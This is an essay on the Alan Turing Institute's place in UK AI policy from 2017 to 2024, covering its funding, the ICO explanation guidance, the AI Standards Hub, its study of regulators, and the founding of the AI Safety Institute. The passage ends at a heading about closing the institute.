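# The Alan Turing Institute in UK AI policy, from the AI Sector Deal to the AI Opportunities Action Plan

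## The founding of the institute and the AI Sector Deal of 2017–2018

The Alan Turing Institute is the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence (AI). Five universities and a public research funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), founded it in 2015, and its headquarters are in the British Library in London. It is a charity, legally independent of the government but funded mostly by public money. In the financial year 2024–25, government grants (£24.16 million) and government contracts (£12.94 million) made up about three quarters of its £48.97 million income, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE*. Since 2017 the government has set out its plans for AI in four main documents: the AI Sector Deal (2018), the National AI Strategy (2021), a white paper on regulation (2023) and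 the AI Opportunities Action Plan (2025). Each time, ministers had to decide which jobs to give the institute and which to give to other organisations.

### Origins and legal form

The idea for the institute came from the Council for Science and Technology, a group of experts that advises the prime minister. In June 2013 its co-chairs, Mark Walport and Nancy Rothwell, sent Downing Street a five-page letter, *The Age of Algorithms*. Most of it concerned skills, covering computing teachers, the mathematics curriculum, a computer literacy campaign and university courses in data science. Only the last of its six recommendations was for a national centre for research on algorithms and the use of data science, which the council thought "could fittingly be named the 'Alan Turing Centre'". The centre's proposed functions were mostly research, training and contact between universities and business,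 but they also included "technically informed advice to policy makers" on the wider implications of algorithms.

The Government Office for Science then prepared a plan and a budget bid, according to the UK government's *How expert advice inspired the national centre for data science* (2026). George Osborne, the chancellor, announced £42 million over five years for the institute in his March 2014 Budget. The government's news story on the announcement, *Plans for world class research centre in the UK* (2014), described an institute for big data that would bring together theory and practical application, but left out the advice to policy makers.

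The founding universities were Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, Warwick and University College London. Each contributed £5 million, according to the University of Cambridge, for a total of £25 million. The government's share came through EPSRC, which in 2015 awarded the institute a £42 million grant, made up of £22 million for running costs and £20 million for capital spending.

The institute is a registered charity and a company limited by guarantee, which has members in place of shareholders. According to EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024), a board of trustees, the company's articles and a joint venture agreement between the founders govern it. Its charitable status limits what a minister can do. According to *The Independence of Charities from the State*, by the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, a charity must exist to carry out its own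 charitable purposes. A body that exists to implement a government's policies or follow its directions is not a charity, even if its daily work looks much the same. Trustees must act solely in the charity's interests, whoever appointed them, and a funder may not insist on a board seat to protect its money. EPSRC, a founder and the core funder, had an official on the institute's board at the time of the 2023 review, but on the commission's reading his duty as a board member was to the institute.

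Trustees may still accept money on quite prescriptive terms, so long as both sides settle those terms at the outset and the trustees think they fit the charity's purposes. They may not promise to comply with whatever the funder decides later. The Charity Commission also concedes that funding authorities usually have the stronger bargaining position. So a minister cannot simply order the institute to do something, but the government can attach conditions to a grant, as EPSRC's reviewers did when they made reform of the institute's governance a condition of further core funding. It can also buy work under contract, and the institute's income from government contracts rose from £2.86 million in 2020–21 to £12.94 million four years later. Finally, it can give the institute a mandate, either through a title or through a task that a policy document assigns to it by name.

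### Four tasks from the Hall–Pesenti review

The first large mandate came from outside government. In 2017 ministers had an independent review of how to grow the AI industry from Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, an AI executive who was at Facebook by the time the government replied. They made 18 proposals, which the government published on 15 October 2017 as *Recommendations of the review* (2017). Four of them involved the institute:

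1. It should become the national institute for AI as well as data science, put AI at the centre of its mission, and stop being a club of five universities.
2. It should be the partner in an international fellowship programme, the Turing AI Fellowships, with a dedicated fund to recruit researchers from around the world.
3. With EPSRC and two other public bodies, the Science and Technology Facilities Council and Jisc, it should coordinate the demand for computing capacity for AI research and negotiate on behalf of British researchers.
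4. With the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, it should develop a framework for explaining decisions that AI systems make.

These are very different jobs. Running a fellowship scheme is ordinary work for a research institute. Negotiating for computing time would have made the institute an agent for the whole research community, including its rivals for grants, and the framework with the ICO would bring it close to regulation. Hall and Pesenti wanted a new UK AI Council, rather than the institute, to advise ministers on AI strategy.

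The institute added AI to its mission in 2017, before the government had formally responded to the review.

### What the government asked for in the deal

The AI Sector Deal was part of Theresa May's Industrial Strategy. Sector deals were agreements between the government and an industry, with commitments on both sides, meant to raise the industry's productivity. In the Industrial Strategy white paper of November 2017, the government announced that AI would be among the first industries to have one, along with life sciences, construction and the car industry. It published the AI deal five months later. Margot James, the digital minister, welcomed its publication "today" in *Margot James' statement on AI Sector Deal*, dated 26 April 2018. Sources therefore date the deal to either 2017, when the government announced it, or 2018, when it published the text.

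The UK government's *AI Sector Deal* mentions the institute under several headings. The government committed to support the institute's expansion, create a Turing fellowship with an initial cohort of ten, have the institute write guidance with the ICO, and draw on the institute's forthcoming reviews of AI in different industries. The deal also lists £42 million from EPSRC, with £30 million from the institute's partners Lloyd's Register, Intel and Arm. It cites a research agreement between the institute and Rolls-Royce as an example of business investment, not as something the government had asked for.

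The institute's expansion was nearly complete when ministers promised to support it. Birmingham, Exeter, Leeds, Manchester, Newcastle and Queen Mary University of London had signed up since November 2017, and the University of Bristol announced that it and Southampton would follow. This brought the total to thirteen universities, all in England except Edinburgh, and ended the first phase of growth. The government's plans in the deal went further, with universities in all four nations of the UK hosting Turing fellows to make it "a truly national institute".

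The fellowships took longer, and they moved away from the institute. The government announced them in February 2019 as part of an AI skills package. Research Professional News named the first five fellows, including Neil Lawrence of Cambridge and Yarin Gal of Oxford, and reported that they would join the institute (*Government announces funding package for research in artificial intelligence and bioscience*). In its May 2019 progress report, *AI Sector Deal – one year on*, the government still expected the institute to deliver the first mid-career cohort that October. By 2021 it put the scheme's funding at £46 million.

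The Turing AI Fellowships continued after the deal ended. On 16 November 2026 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding body that includes EPSRC, announced 20 more fellows, with over £39 million of government money. Seventeen hold Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships, for experts in other fields who want to use AI in their research. The other three hold Global Fellowships, which bring leading AI researchers to the UK. EPSRC delivers both schemes. Despite the shared name, funding for Turing AI Fellowships is not funding for the Alan Turing Institute.

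The industry reviews had much less visible influence. The government had said only that it would "refer to" them when considering AI adoption, and its closing account, *Achievements under the AI Sector Deal* (2021), did not mention them. For a review of AI in the public sector, the government turned to Faculty, an AI consultancy. In 2019, however, ministers credited the institute with signing research agreements with the DATAIA Institute in France and three Japanese institutes, which they had not asked it to do.

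The review's list of tasks for the institute included coordinating demand for computing, which would have given it some control over a scarce resource. The deal left this task out, and it went instead to UKRI, the parent body of the institute's funder. The government pointed to a new eInfrastructure Advisory Board there, which would advise UKRI's chief executive on high-performance computing. The University of Cambridge also opened its supercomputer to AI companies.

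### Where the £42 million came from

The headline figure for the deal was a package of up to £950 million. It had two parts: up to £603 million of newly allocated money from government, industry and universities, and up to £342 million from existing budgets. The government did not itemise the second part. But EPSRC's contributions to the deal include £300 million for research in data science and AI and £42 million for the institute, and

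£300 million + £42 million = £342 million.

The figures add up exactly, but this is not conclusive. The same list includes a third EPSRC item, £83 million for 159 AI grants, and the total would no longer match if that item were counted separately. The grants may already be included in the £300 million, but this is unclear from the text of the deal.

The history of the grant is better evidence. Osborne announced £42 million for the institute in 2014, and EPSRC awarded that amount in 2015. The institute's annual report for 2020–21 lists its core funding from EPSRC as the £42 million of 2015 and a further £10 million, awarded in November 2019 to cover core costs until March 2022 (Alan Turing Institute, 2021). Half of the £42 million was for running costs, and the institute had received all of that half by March 2020. The report lists no second award of £42 million. Almost certainly, then, the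 government was counting the founding grant again, three years after EPSRC had awarded it, and the deal gave the institute no new core funding.

New money for particular projects came separately in December 2018, when UKRI announced £48 million for two research programmes that it would run with the institute, as the University of Southampton reported in *£48 million funding boost to spearhead new research* (2018). According to the University of Oxford, one programme applied AI to engineering, health, science and government, and involved five research councils, with policy support from the Home Office among others. The other was a collaboration with the British Library. The sum was larger than the founding grant, but it was tied to the programmes and the institute could not treat it as its own. By March 2021 the institute owed UKRI £4.2 million in repayments on the science and government programme.

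The institute took on more work without a larger core grant. Its founding award for running costs works out at £4.4 million a year over five years. The £10 million that followed came to about £4 million or £5 million a year, although the institute's remit now included AI and it had thirteen universities to serve. In *The Alan Turing Institute 21/22*, UKRI called this a short-term commitment to keep core activity going, and it added money in 2021–22 to help the institute become "more open" and national. The institute's risk register for 2020–21 included uncertainty over its long-term viability while its funding was under review. The core grant later rose, and stood at £15 million a year by the time of EPSRC's review in 2023.

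### The jobs that went to new bodies

The institute got its title and a handful of tasks, but ministers set up separate bodies to handle AI policy. The AI Council, made up of leading figures from industry and universities, was to give strategic leadership, oversee the deal and advise the government. The Office for Artificial Intelligence (usually the Office for AI), a new unit inside government, was to carry out the deal and the wider AI strategy, and report regularly to the council. The government also set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to advise on the measures needed for safe and ethical uses of data and AI.

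In its 2013 letter, the Council for Science and Technology had wanted its centre to advise policy makers on the wider implications of algorithms, but in 2018 that work was divided between the AI Council and the ethics centre. The government gave no reason for not giving it to the institute. Charity law may be one explanation, because civil servants in the Office for AI could act on a minister's instruction the same day, whereas the institute's trustees could not lawfully bind themselves to do so. Another, simpler explanation is that Hall and Pesenti had asked for a council and the government agreed.

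The government had planned to hold the AI Council's first meeting in the second quarter of 2018, but a year later it was still promising one "by summer 2019". By then it had appointed a chair, the entrepreneur Tabitha Goldstaub, and made Hall the council's champion for skills. The ethics centre had begun reviews of bias in algorithmic decisions and of the use of data to shape what people see online, subjects that a national institute for AI might have expected to be asked to study. The council closed in 2023, and early in 2024 the science ministry absorbed the Office for AI and renamed the ethics centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

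### The guidance on explaining AI decisions

The joint work with the ICO took the institute further into governance than any other commitment. Hall and Pesenti had asked for a "framework", which became the more modest "guidance" in the deal. The two bodies published it in May 2020 as *Explaining decisions made with AI*. The government named the institute only once in its 2021 list of achievements under the deal, for its work on this guidance.

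The guidance is for organisations that use AI to make decisions about people, or to help staff make them. Take a bank that refuses a loan on the strength of a model's score. The ICO and the institute distinguish six kinds of explanation that the applicant might want:

- the reasons for the decision, in plain language (the "rationale");
- who is responsible for the system, and whom to ask for a human review;
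- what data the bank used, and how;
- what it did to make the decisions fair;
- what it did to make the system accurate, reliable and secure;
- what effects the system may have on the applicant and on society.

An organisation has to choose which of these matter most in its setting, and should do so early, because the choice affects what data it collects and what sort of model it can use. A bank that picks a model nobody can interpret will struggle to give a rationale afterwards. The guidance also covers how to turn a model's output into reasons a layperson can follow, how to train the staff who pass them on, and what records and policies managers should keep.

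The guidance is not a statutory code of practice, and an organisation that ignores it has not broken the law for that reason alone. The legal duties come from data protection law, which, when the guidance appeared, required organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain decisions made entirely by machine. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricted such decisions. These provisions left much open, including what counted as meaningful, so the guidance set out the ICO's view of good practice. Because the ICO also enforces the law, a careful company had much more reason to follow the guidance than it would have had to follow a paper by the institute alone.

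It is harder to say how many organisations followed the guidance. The institute told EPSRC's reviewers that it was the world's most cited guidance on explaining AI-assisted decisions, and listed it among its most significant achievements. Citations are some evidence of influence on other people who write about the subject, but little evidence of whether a refused borrower gets a better explanation.

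The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22 with provisions that permit wholly automated decisions in more circumstances, subject to safeguards. These include a requirement to give people information about the decisions taken about them. After the Act passed, the ICO marked its existing data protection guidance as under review. The need to explain decisions remains, and the practical advice on how to do so still applies, but anyone who relies on the 2020 text in 2026 has to check its account of the law against the new provisions.

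## The National AI Strategy of 2021: standards, public-sector guidance and advice to regulators

In January 2021 the AI Council, the advisory body that came out of the sector deal, called on the government to write a national strategy for AI. Boris Johnson's government published one that September. The *National AI Strategy* (2021) set out a ten-year plan with three "pillars": investing in the people, data, computing power and finance that AI needs, spreading its benefits to every industry and region, and governing it well. Ministers gave the institute work under the first and third pillars.

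### What ministers asked of the institute

Each pillar ends with a numbered list of actions, and only one action names the institute. The government would work with it to update their guidance on AI ethics and safety in the public sector. The timetable at the front lists this update among the actions for the "next 12 months and beyond", but it was only partly new, since the chapter on governance describes it as work in progress.

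The chapter on research gives the institute a much bigger role. UKRI was to start a National AI Research and Innovation Programme to connect work that had developed discipline by discipline. Ministers wanted groups of researchers and companies around the country to form a network "with the Alan Turing Institute as its hub". The institute would convene and coordinate the programme, and businesses and government departments would go through it to find expertise. This resembles the position that Hall and Pesenti had wanted for it on computing. But the strategy gave the institute no budget or powers for this role, so it would have had to coordinate researchers whose grants came from someone else. The strategy's list of actions describes the programme only as a way to align UKRI's funding and stimulate new investment.

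The strategy also describes work that the institute had already done or begun. The government and the institute were working with regulators to examine how well the regulators could cope with AI. The institute had also surveyed the AI community with the AI Council, and ministers used the results to support their plans. For example, 81% of respondents saw significant barriers to recruiting and keeping top AI talent in their field, and only 18% thought the existing workforce had enough training in AI. The strategy also lists the institute among public investments totalling more than £2.3 billion since 2014. The list gives a figure for the Turing AI Fellowships but not for the institute itself.

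The strategy gave most of the governance work to bodies inside government. The Office for AI was to write a white paper on regulation, promised for early 2022, and coordinate assessment of AI's long-term risks. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation would publish a plan for AI "assurance", meaning checks that buyers and regulators can use to judge whether a system is trustworthy. The Central Digital and Data Office, in the Cabinet Office, was working towards a standard for how public bodies disclose the algorithms they use. The government said it would work with "leading researchers" on catastrophic risks, but did not name the institute.

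The strategy also included a plan to pilot an AI Standards Hub, but did not specify who would run it. It named two partners on standards, the British Standards Institution (BSI) and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which is responsible for the UK's measurement standards. Four months later, the institute was chosen to run the hub.

### The AI Standards Hub

In 2018 the government agreed with a House of Lords committee that a general law on AI would be premature, and that existing regulators should deal with AI in their own fields. It reopened the question in 2021, but in the meantime companies had to work with existing laws, such as those on data protection, equality and medical devices. These laws often set duties in general terms, so the maker of a diagnostic tool may know that the tool has to be safe but not how to measure its error rate, which patients to test it on, or what records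 to keep.

Technical standards can fill in this sort of detail. They set out agreed definitions, methods and processes, and are written by committees drawn largely from industry, in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Companies are generally free to ignore them, but an auditor can certify a company against a standard, a customer can require one in a contract, and a regulator can treat compliance as a way to meet a legal duty. In 2021 ISO and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), were preparing ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how an organisation should manage its use of AI. In a country with no AI statute, the members of these committees have considerable influence over what "reliable" or "explainable" means in practice, and the government wanted more of them to be British.

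Chris Philp, the technology minister, confirmed on 12 January 2022 that the institute would lead the pilot, with support from BSI and NPL. According to the UK government's *New UK initiative to shape global standards for Artificial Intelligence*, BSI represents the UK at ISO, the IEC and the European standards organisations, which already gave it a formal route into their committees, and NPL had expertise in measurement. The institute was to lead round tables on what the hub should do, and its chief executive, Adrian Smith, offered its networks as a way to involve people from outside the standards community.

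The hub opened to the public on 12 October 2022, according to the Henry Royce Institute's *Launch of AI Standards Hub*. The government had changed in the meantime, as Computer Weekly's *Turing launches government-backed AI standards information hub* pointed out, but the new one kept up its support. The AI Standards Hub divides its work into four parts:

- an "observatory", whose main component is a searchable database of AI standards, both published and in development;
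- events and online forums where companies, regulators, academics and civil society groups can agree on priorities;
- training in how standards bodies work and how to use what they publish;
- research, such as studies of where standards are missing.

The hub helps others to write and use standards rather than writing them itself. It particularly helps small companies and civil society organisations, which standards committees have traditionally lacked. The plans for the pilot were similar, but had a strand on collaboration with similar initiatives abroad instead of one on research.

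The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport and the Office for AI backed the pilot, though the January 2022 announcement did not state the value of their support. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) took over responsibility for AI in 2023 and was funding the hub by early 2024.

The institute presented the hub at the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *AI Standards Hub* (2025). In March 2026 the hub held its second global summit, in Glasgow, with partners including the OECD and the UN human rights office. By then the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which assesses the organisations that test and certify products, had joined the partnership, and Florian Ostmann, who had led the hub at the institute, had moved to the London School of Economics. The programme published by the AI Standards Hub lists seven speakers from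 NPL, five from BSI and three from the institute. A speaker list is weak evidence of who runs an organisation, but the institute was clearly no longer the hub's dominant public voice.

Newer government-backed work in the same area has gone to other organisations. In January 2026 NPL announced a Centre for AI Measurement, which Think Digital Partners' *NPL to lead new centre for AI measurement* (2026) described as a single national capability for research, testing and work with industry on assurance. In June the government launched a consortium on AI assurance with BCS, the professional body for computing, as reported in Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). NPL specialises in measurement, so its choice to lead the centre need not reflect badly on the Turing Institute.

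The hub's effect is hard to tell. The government noted in 2024 that many respondents to its consultation on AI regulation had praised the hub, as two of the institute's researchers pointed out (Thomas and Krook, *What does the government's white paper consultation response mean*). That is decent evidence that people found it useful, but the government had set it up to increase the British contribution to international standards. Evidence of such an increase would be new British committee members who came through the hub, or a clause that they had added to a standard or kept out of one. A count of British-led projects would not be enough, because the UK was already leading four AI projects at ISO and the IEC in 2021, before the hub existed.

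### Guidance for the public sector

The guidance that ministers wanted to update, *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, dates from 2019. The institute wrote it with the Office for AI and the Government Digital Service for people who design, buy or run AI systems in public bodies. It describes the harms these systems can do, including discrimination, invasion of privacy and decisions that nobody can explain, and proposes measures against them under four principles: fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency. Accountability requires a person to be answerable for each stage of a system's design and use, and the team to keep records that an outsider could audit. Sustainability covers a system's long-term effects on people as well as its technical safety.

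A civil servant could agree with all of this without knowing how to apply it to a project, so the government wanted the update to include interactive workbooks as well as the latest research. In a footnote to the strategy, it explained that the workbooks would increase adoption of the guidance by engaging civil servants in workshops covering an AI project from design to use. Ministers evidently thought that more public bodies could be using the 2019 guidance.

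In 2023, about two years after the strategy, the institute published the workbooks the government had asked for as *AI ethics and governance in practice*. Early in 2024 Thomas and Krook, who worked for the institute, wrote that the workbooks were already helping people put several of the white paper's principles into practice, but they did not name a department or describe a project that had turned out differently because of them.

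Delivery of the workbooks is therefore much better documented than their effect. A stronger test would be whether a department had delayed, redesigned or abandoned a system after working through them. Such guidance depends on officials choosing to use it, but the government also had firmer tools. The Crown Commercial Service, which negotiates contracts for the public sector, had built a baseline ethics assessment into its purchasing system for AI, so that suppliers would bid only if they could meet a tender's ethical and technical terms. It had aligned that system with separate guidelines on buying AI, which the Office for AI had helped to draft.

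### The study of regulators

In 2021 ministers were considering three broad options for regulating AI: removing some existing rules, leaving each regulator to deal with AI in its own field, or adding principles that applied across all fields. All three would need regulators who understood the technology, so the Office for AI commissioned the institute to find out whether existing regulators did. The results appeared in July 2022.

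*Common regulatory capacity for AI* (Aitken, Leslie and colleagues, 2022) drew on interviews with staff at regulators of different sizes and in different fields. A working group of regulators convened by the ICO commented throughout. According to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm that summarised the report, the researchers set out to build a survey that could track the readiness of every UK regulator, but there was no single list of regulators to send it to, so they compiled their own. The list ranged from the Bank of England and the Competition and Markets Authority to the Farriers Registration Council, which oversees people who shoe horses. They then piloted the survey alongside the interviews.

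The researchers looked at whether regulators were ready to oversee companies' use of AI and to use AI in their own work. Oversight requires a regulator to understand how companies use AI and whether its rules still fit. Most regulators had little capability to use AI themselves, though the Competition and Markets Authority had built machine-learning tools to look for breaches of consumer law online. Aitken and colleagues thought the two kinds of readiness belonged together, partly because a regulator that uses AI is more credible when it tells others how to use it.

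The researchers found gaps in the regulatory system as a whole, inside organisations and among individual staff. Regulators lacked a common vocabulary and coordinated too little. A company's AI product might fall under several of them, and each could treat its risks as a separate problem. Inside organisations, the main weakness was a lack of what the researchers called "absorptive capacity", the ability to take in new knowledge about AI, share it among colleagues and use it. This gap came up most often, and regulators blamed it largely on a lack of strong senior leadership. Individual staff needed training, and people with the right skills were hard to recruit and keep. Large and small regulators both had these problems.

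The interviewees did not want a single AI regulator, and they were wary of a support unit inside government, which might threaten their independence. They valued the existing forums where regulators met, but these covered only some regulators and lacked secure funding. The researchers proposed an AI and Regulation Common Capacity Hub, which would map risks and gaps in the rules, train staff, build AI tools for regulators to share, and pool experts whom a small regulator could not afford to employ. Membership would be voluntary, and the government would help fund the hub. According to Gilbert + Tobin, the report cited as a precedent PEReN, a French national centre that lends data scientists to regulators of digital platforms.

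The proposed home for this hub was a politically independent centre of excellence in AI, with researchers from many disciplines and a national and international network. The Alan Turing Institute closely fits that description, and its own staff had asked the questions and written up the answers. Regulators who told them that academic institutions offered a "safe space" for frank discussion may have been partly polite. That doesn't make the recommendation wrong, since regulators had good reasons to want such a unit to be independent of ministers, and few British organisations would have qualified to run it. But the government had reason to want a second opinion on which organisation to choose.

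Gilbert + Tobin made the opposite objection, that the proposal was "modestly incremental" compared with the problems the report described. The firm preferred an Australian National University model that gave government departments and the cabinet a formal role, because AI raises political questions that no regulator has the authority to settle.

Of the three governance tasks, this one has the clearest link to a government decision. The Office for AI requested the study while preparing the white paper and cited it there. Thomas and Krook's claim that the research "informed the government's approach" is therefore fair, although the citation doesn't show what ministers took from it. It is harder to show that regulators became more capable as a result. In early 2024 the institute was turning the research into a self-assessment tool for regulators, which appears to be *The AI Regulatory Capability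 Framework and Self-Assessment Tool*. A regulator can use it for a quick overview, or go through its work by stage or activity to find particular weaknesses. Repeated assessments could in principle show whether the gaps of 2022 have narrowed, provided that regulators assess themselves candidly.

### The institute's own strategy

In March 2023 the institute published its own strategy, *Turing 2.0*, which committed it to three "challenges": health, environment and sustainability, and defence and security. These suited the government's plans. In the national strategy, ministers had given health and the transition to net zero as examples of priorities for UKRI's new research programme, and had promised a separate defence AI strategy and a new defence AI centre. The institute could therefore present its research as a means of carrying out national policy, even where ministers had not given it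 a specific task.

The institute made this case mostly by describing what a national institute is for. It quoted the National AI Strategy on AI's importance to the economy and national security, and defined its own remit as national leadership in support of British priorities. It argued that some problems are too large for most universities to take on alone, citing David Grant's independent review of UKRI. As a charity without commercial incentives, it could bring together researchers, data and experts from different fields to work on them. It also promised to help develop global standards for AI, which it was already doing through the hub.

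It also claimed to give government "truly independent, impartial and trusted advice". The two claims are compatible, because an adviser can share a government's aims and still criticise its methods. They become harder to reconcile when the government's priorities change and the adviser depends largely on public money. In 2023 Doug Gurr, the chair of trustees, introduced the three challenges as equally pressing problems for society, but health and the environment later lost that equal status.

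## The regulation white paper of 2023 and the creation of the AI Safety Institute

The government published its white paper on AI regulation on 29 March 2023, about a year late; the Office for AI had promised it for early 2022. Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, presented it to Parliament for DSIT, a ministry less than two months old. In it, ministers cited the Alan Turing Institute's research several times but gave the institute no new task. Over the following year, they set up a government body to test the most advanced AI models, while the Turing Institute's funder reviewed whether to keep funding the institute.

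### Five principles and no new regulator

In the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), ministers kept the policy of 2018, under which existing regulators deal with AI in their own fields. They rejected a new AI regulator, which they thought would confuse matters and clash with the existing ones. Instead, every regulator would apply the same five principles:

- safety, security and robustness: a system should work reliably throughout its life, and its risks should be kept under review;
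- appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when a system is in use and how it reaches its decisions, in as much detail as the risk warrants;
- fairness: a system should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or distort markets;
- accountability and governance: it should be clear who answers for the system at each stage;
- contestability and redress: people whom a decision harms should be able to challenge it.

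The principles had no legal force of their own. Ministers expected to pass a law later requiring regulators to "have due regard" to them, but only if monitoring showed a need. Even under that duty, a regulator could consider a principle and decide that its field required no action. The government also ruled out new rights or routes to redress for the time being, so the fifth principle gave people nothing beyond existing law.

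One of the government's examples is a fictional recruitment company whose software shortlists job applicants and may discriminate against some of them. The equality regulator, the ICO and the inspectorate for employment agencies could issue joint guidance on what to tell applicants, how to test for bias and how rejected applicants could complain. The company could then follow a single set of guidance, but only if the three bodies, which have different powers and priorities, agreed on it.

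Businesses had told the government that this sort of coordination was lacking, and it proposed seven "central functions" to provide it. These included keeping a register of AI risks across the whole economy, checking whether the framework was working, giving guidance to regulators, and monitoring new developments in AI. The government would carry out the functions itself at first. It accepted that a more independent body might do so later, asked whether any existing organisation should take some of them on, and planned to agree partnerships within a year. Ministers did not suggest the Alan Turing Institute, although as the national institute for AI it was an obvious candidate.

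### Where the institute appears in the white paper

The government mentioned five pieces of the institute's work, all of which already existed:

- a 2021 publication with the Council of Europe on AI, human rights and democracy, cited twice as evidence of the risks;
- the guidance with the ICO on explaining AI decisions, in a case study that dates it to 2021, a year late;
- the 2022 study of regulators' readiness for AI;
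- the AI Standards Hub, with a footnote explaining that the institute led it;
- research on "data justice" for the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum, which the UK had supported with £1 million and which involved 12 partners in low- and middle-income countries.

It is unclear whether the institute was also consulted. The government reported more than 130 responses to its July 2022 policy paper and meetings with 39 organisations and individuals, but did not name them.

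The hub had the most to gain of the five, because the UK government wanted regulators to promote technical standards. Regulators would start with general standards, such as those on managing risk, then move to standards on particular problems such as bias, and finally to standards for a single industry, such as medical devices. Few regulators knew the field well enough to choose among these standards, and the hub existed to help them. Ministers promised to keep supporting standards through the hub, but announced no new money or duties.

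The influence of the study of regulators is harder to trace, because its ideas reappear without the study being named. The government's list of "capability gaps" included the difficulty in absorbing and sharing knowledge about AI that Aitken and colleagues had described. The government also raised the possibility of "a common pool of expertise" and asked respondents whether a pooled team of AI experts would be the best way to help regulators. Two jobs that the researchers had proposed for their shared hub, mapping risks and finding gaps in the rules, became central functions.

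Ministers chose a support unit inside government rather than an independent hub, at least to begin with, although regulators were wary of this arrangement. They suggested building on the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of four large regulators, as an alternative to the pool of experts.

It is uncertain how much of this came from the institute. The government cited the study as one source among several, and some respondents in 2022 had suggested a "Centre for AI Governance" with many of the same functions. The study probably helped persuade officials that the problem was real, but they devised their own response.

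### Criticism from the institute's own researchers

Two months after the white paper appeared, two of the institute's researchers, Alexander Babuta and Christopher Thomas, published an academic article on it with four co-authors. In *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023) thought the government's basic approach was sound because the risks of AI depend heavily on how it is used, so a regulator that knows medicine or policing may write better rules than a general AI law would. They also thought guidance was easier to change than a statute, and noted that the European Union was already having to revise its draft AI Act to deal with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

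They were much less happy with the government's wider policy on regulation. A system that relies on existing regulators needs strong ones, and they gave three cases in which ministers had weakened oversight or failed to strengthen it. A data protection bill would have required government approval for the ICO's codes of practice and given the ICO a duty to consider growth and innovation. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had lost its promised statutory independence, along with a mandate that obliged ministers to respond publicly to its recommendations. A unit set up in 2021 to police competition among large technology companies still lacked the legal powers to do so. They argued that weak checks would not help innovation either, because scandals would reduce public trust in AI and legal uncertainty would make organisations hesitate to use it.

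Their other main doubt concerned general-purpose AI. If one model is built into products for hospitals, banks and schools, several regulators have an interest in it but none is responsible for the model itself. Regulators might also interpret the five principles differently, which would allow companies to look for the most lenient regulator. Roberts and colleagues doubted that even a well-resourced central team could coordinate the regulators, and the government had not said what resources its team would have.

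The article expressed its authors' views, not the institute's. It is still relevant to the suspicion that a largely publicly funded body will be too close to government policy, since two of the institute's staff had publicly called the government's deregulation misguided. Their praise for the AI Standards Hub deserves more caution because the institute led the Hub.

### The government's response of February 2024

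The UK government replied to its consultation in February 2024 with *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), which has the same title as the white paper. By then the government had begun to set up the central functions inside DSIT, with a new team of specialists in data science, engineering, economics and law to monitor risks. It asked 14 regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April and announced £10 million to help regulators develop expertise and practical tools. This funding was the most direct answer to the weaknesses the institute had described in 2022, but it was for the regulators, not for a shared centre at the institute or elsewhere.

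The institute was developing guidance with Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, on the AI skills that people need, from ordinary citizens to professionals. UKRI also promised to improve the links between regulators and the researchers it funded. It named the institute as one of several sources of expertise, alongside Responsible AI UK, a research programme on trustworthy systems, and UKRI's centres for doctoral students. On the same day, the government announced £80 million for nine new AI research hubs around the country.

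In their commentary on the response, Thomas and Krook pointed to work the institute had begun before the white paper: its study of regulators, the standards hub and the workbooks.

The response also changed the government's position on the most capable models. In March 2023 ministers had called it "premature" to regulate them specifically, while admitting that large language models were unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit. The government now accepted that such systems "challenge a context-based approach" and set out a case for binding requirements on the few companies that develop them, but said it would legislate only once it understood the risks better. Roberts and colleagues had identified the same gap nine months earlier, but there is no sign that their article changed ministers' minds, and ChatGPT and its successors had by then made the problem obvious.

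### A government body for the most advanced models

To understand those risks, the government needed people who could examine the models. It had announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in March 2023 and gave it an initial £100 million in April. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on vast amounts of data, that can be adapted to many tasks. In the white paper, the taskforce's purpose was to build British capability and secure the technology's benefits. The taskforce turned towards safety over the summer and became the AI Safety Institute in November, when the government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

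The AI Safety Institute had a narrower job than the Alan Turing Institute, which had to cover data science and AI across every discipline, train people, advise policy makers and inform the public. The new institute would lead safety research within government and test the most powerful AI systems for dangerous capabilities before and after their release. Testing had begun by February 2024.

The AI Safety Institute was part of DSIT, so ministers could set and change its priorities, whereas the Alan Turing Institute, as a charity, was free to turn down work that ministers wanted done. The AI Safety Institute had no statutory powers to compel companies to cooperate.

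The taskforce's first £100 million was more than six times the Alan Turing Institute's annual core grant of £15 million. The government had about 20 people working on AI policy in February 2023. By the end of the year it had more than 160, counting the AI Safety Institute, and it planned to have over 270 in 2024.

Access to models may have mattered even more, because a laboratory that can test a model only after its release cannot warn anyone beforehand. At the summit, leading developers voluntarily agreed to share their most powerful models with governments for testing. This agreement did not extend to the Alan Turing Institute, which was a charity with university and corporate partners. The institute could have worked on the government's behalf, but each company would have had to trust another organisation with its most valuable software.

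The Alan Turing Institute was also a less natural choice because testing frontier models was not among the three challenges in its March 2023 strategy. EPSRC's reviewers soon reported that some officials outside its usual government partners had found it too slow.

The Alan Turing Institute and the AI Safety Institute were, at best, at an early stage of cooperation. Yarin Gal, one of the first Turing AI Fellows, spoke to the reviewers as a representative of the taskforce. At the end of 2023, however, the reviewers listed the AI Safety Institute among several organisations with which the Alan Turing Institute had no agreed division of roles. They wanted a clear statement of who did what, to avoid duplication.

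### The case for closing the institute

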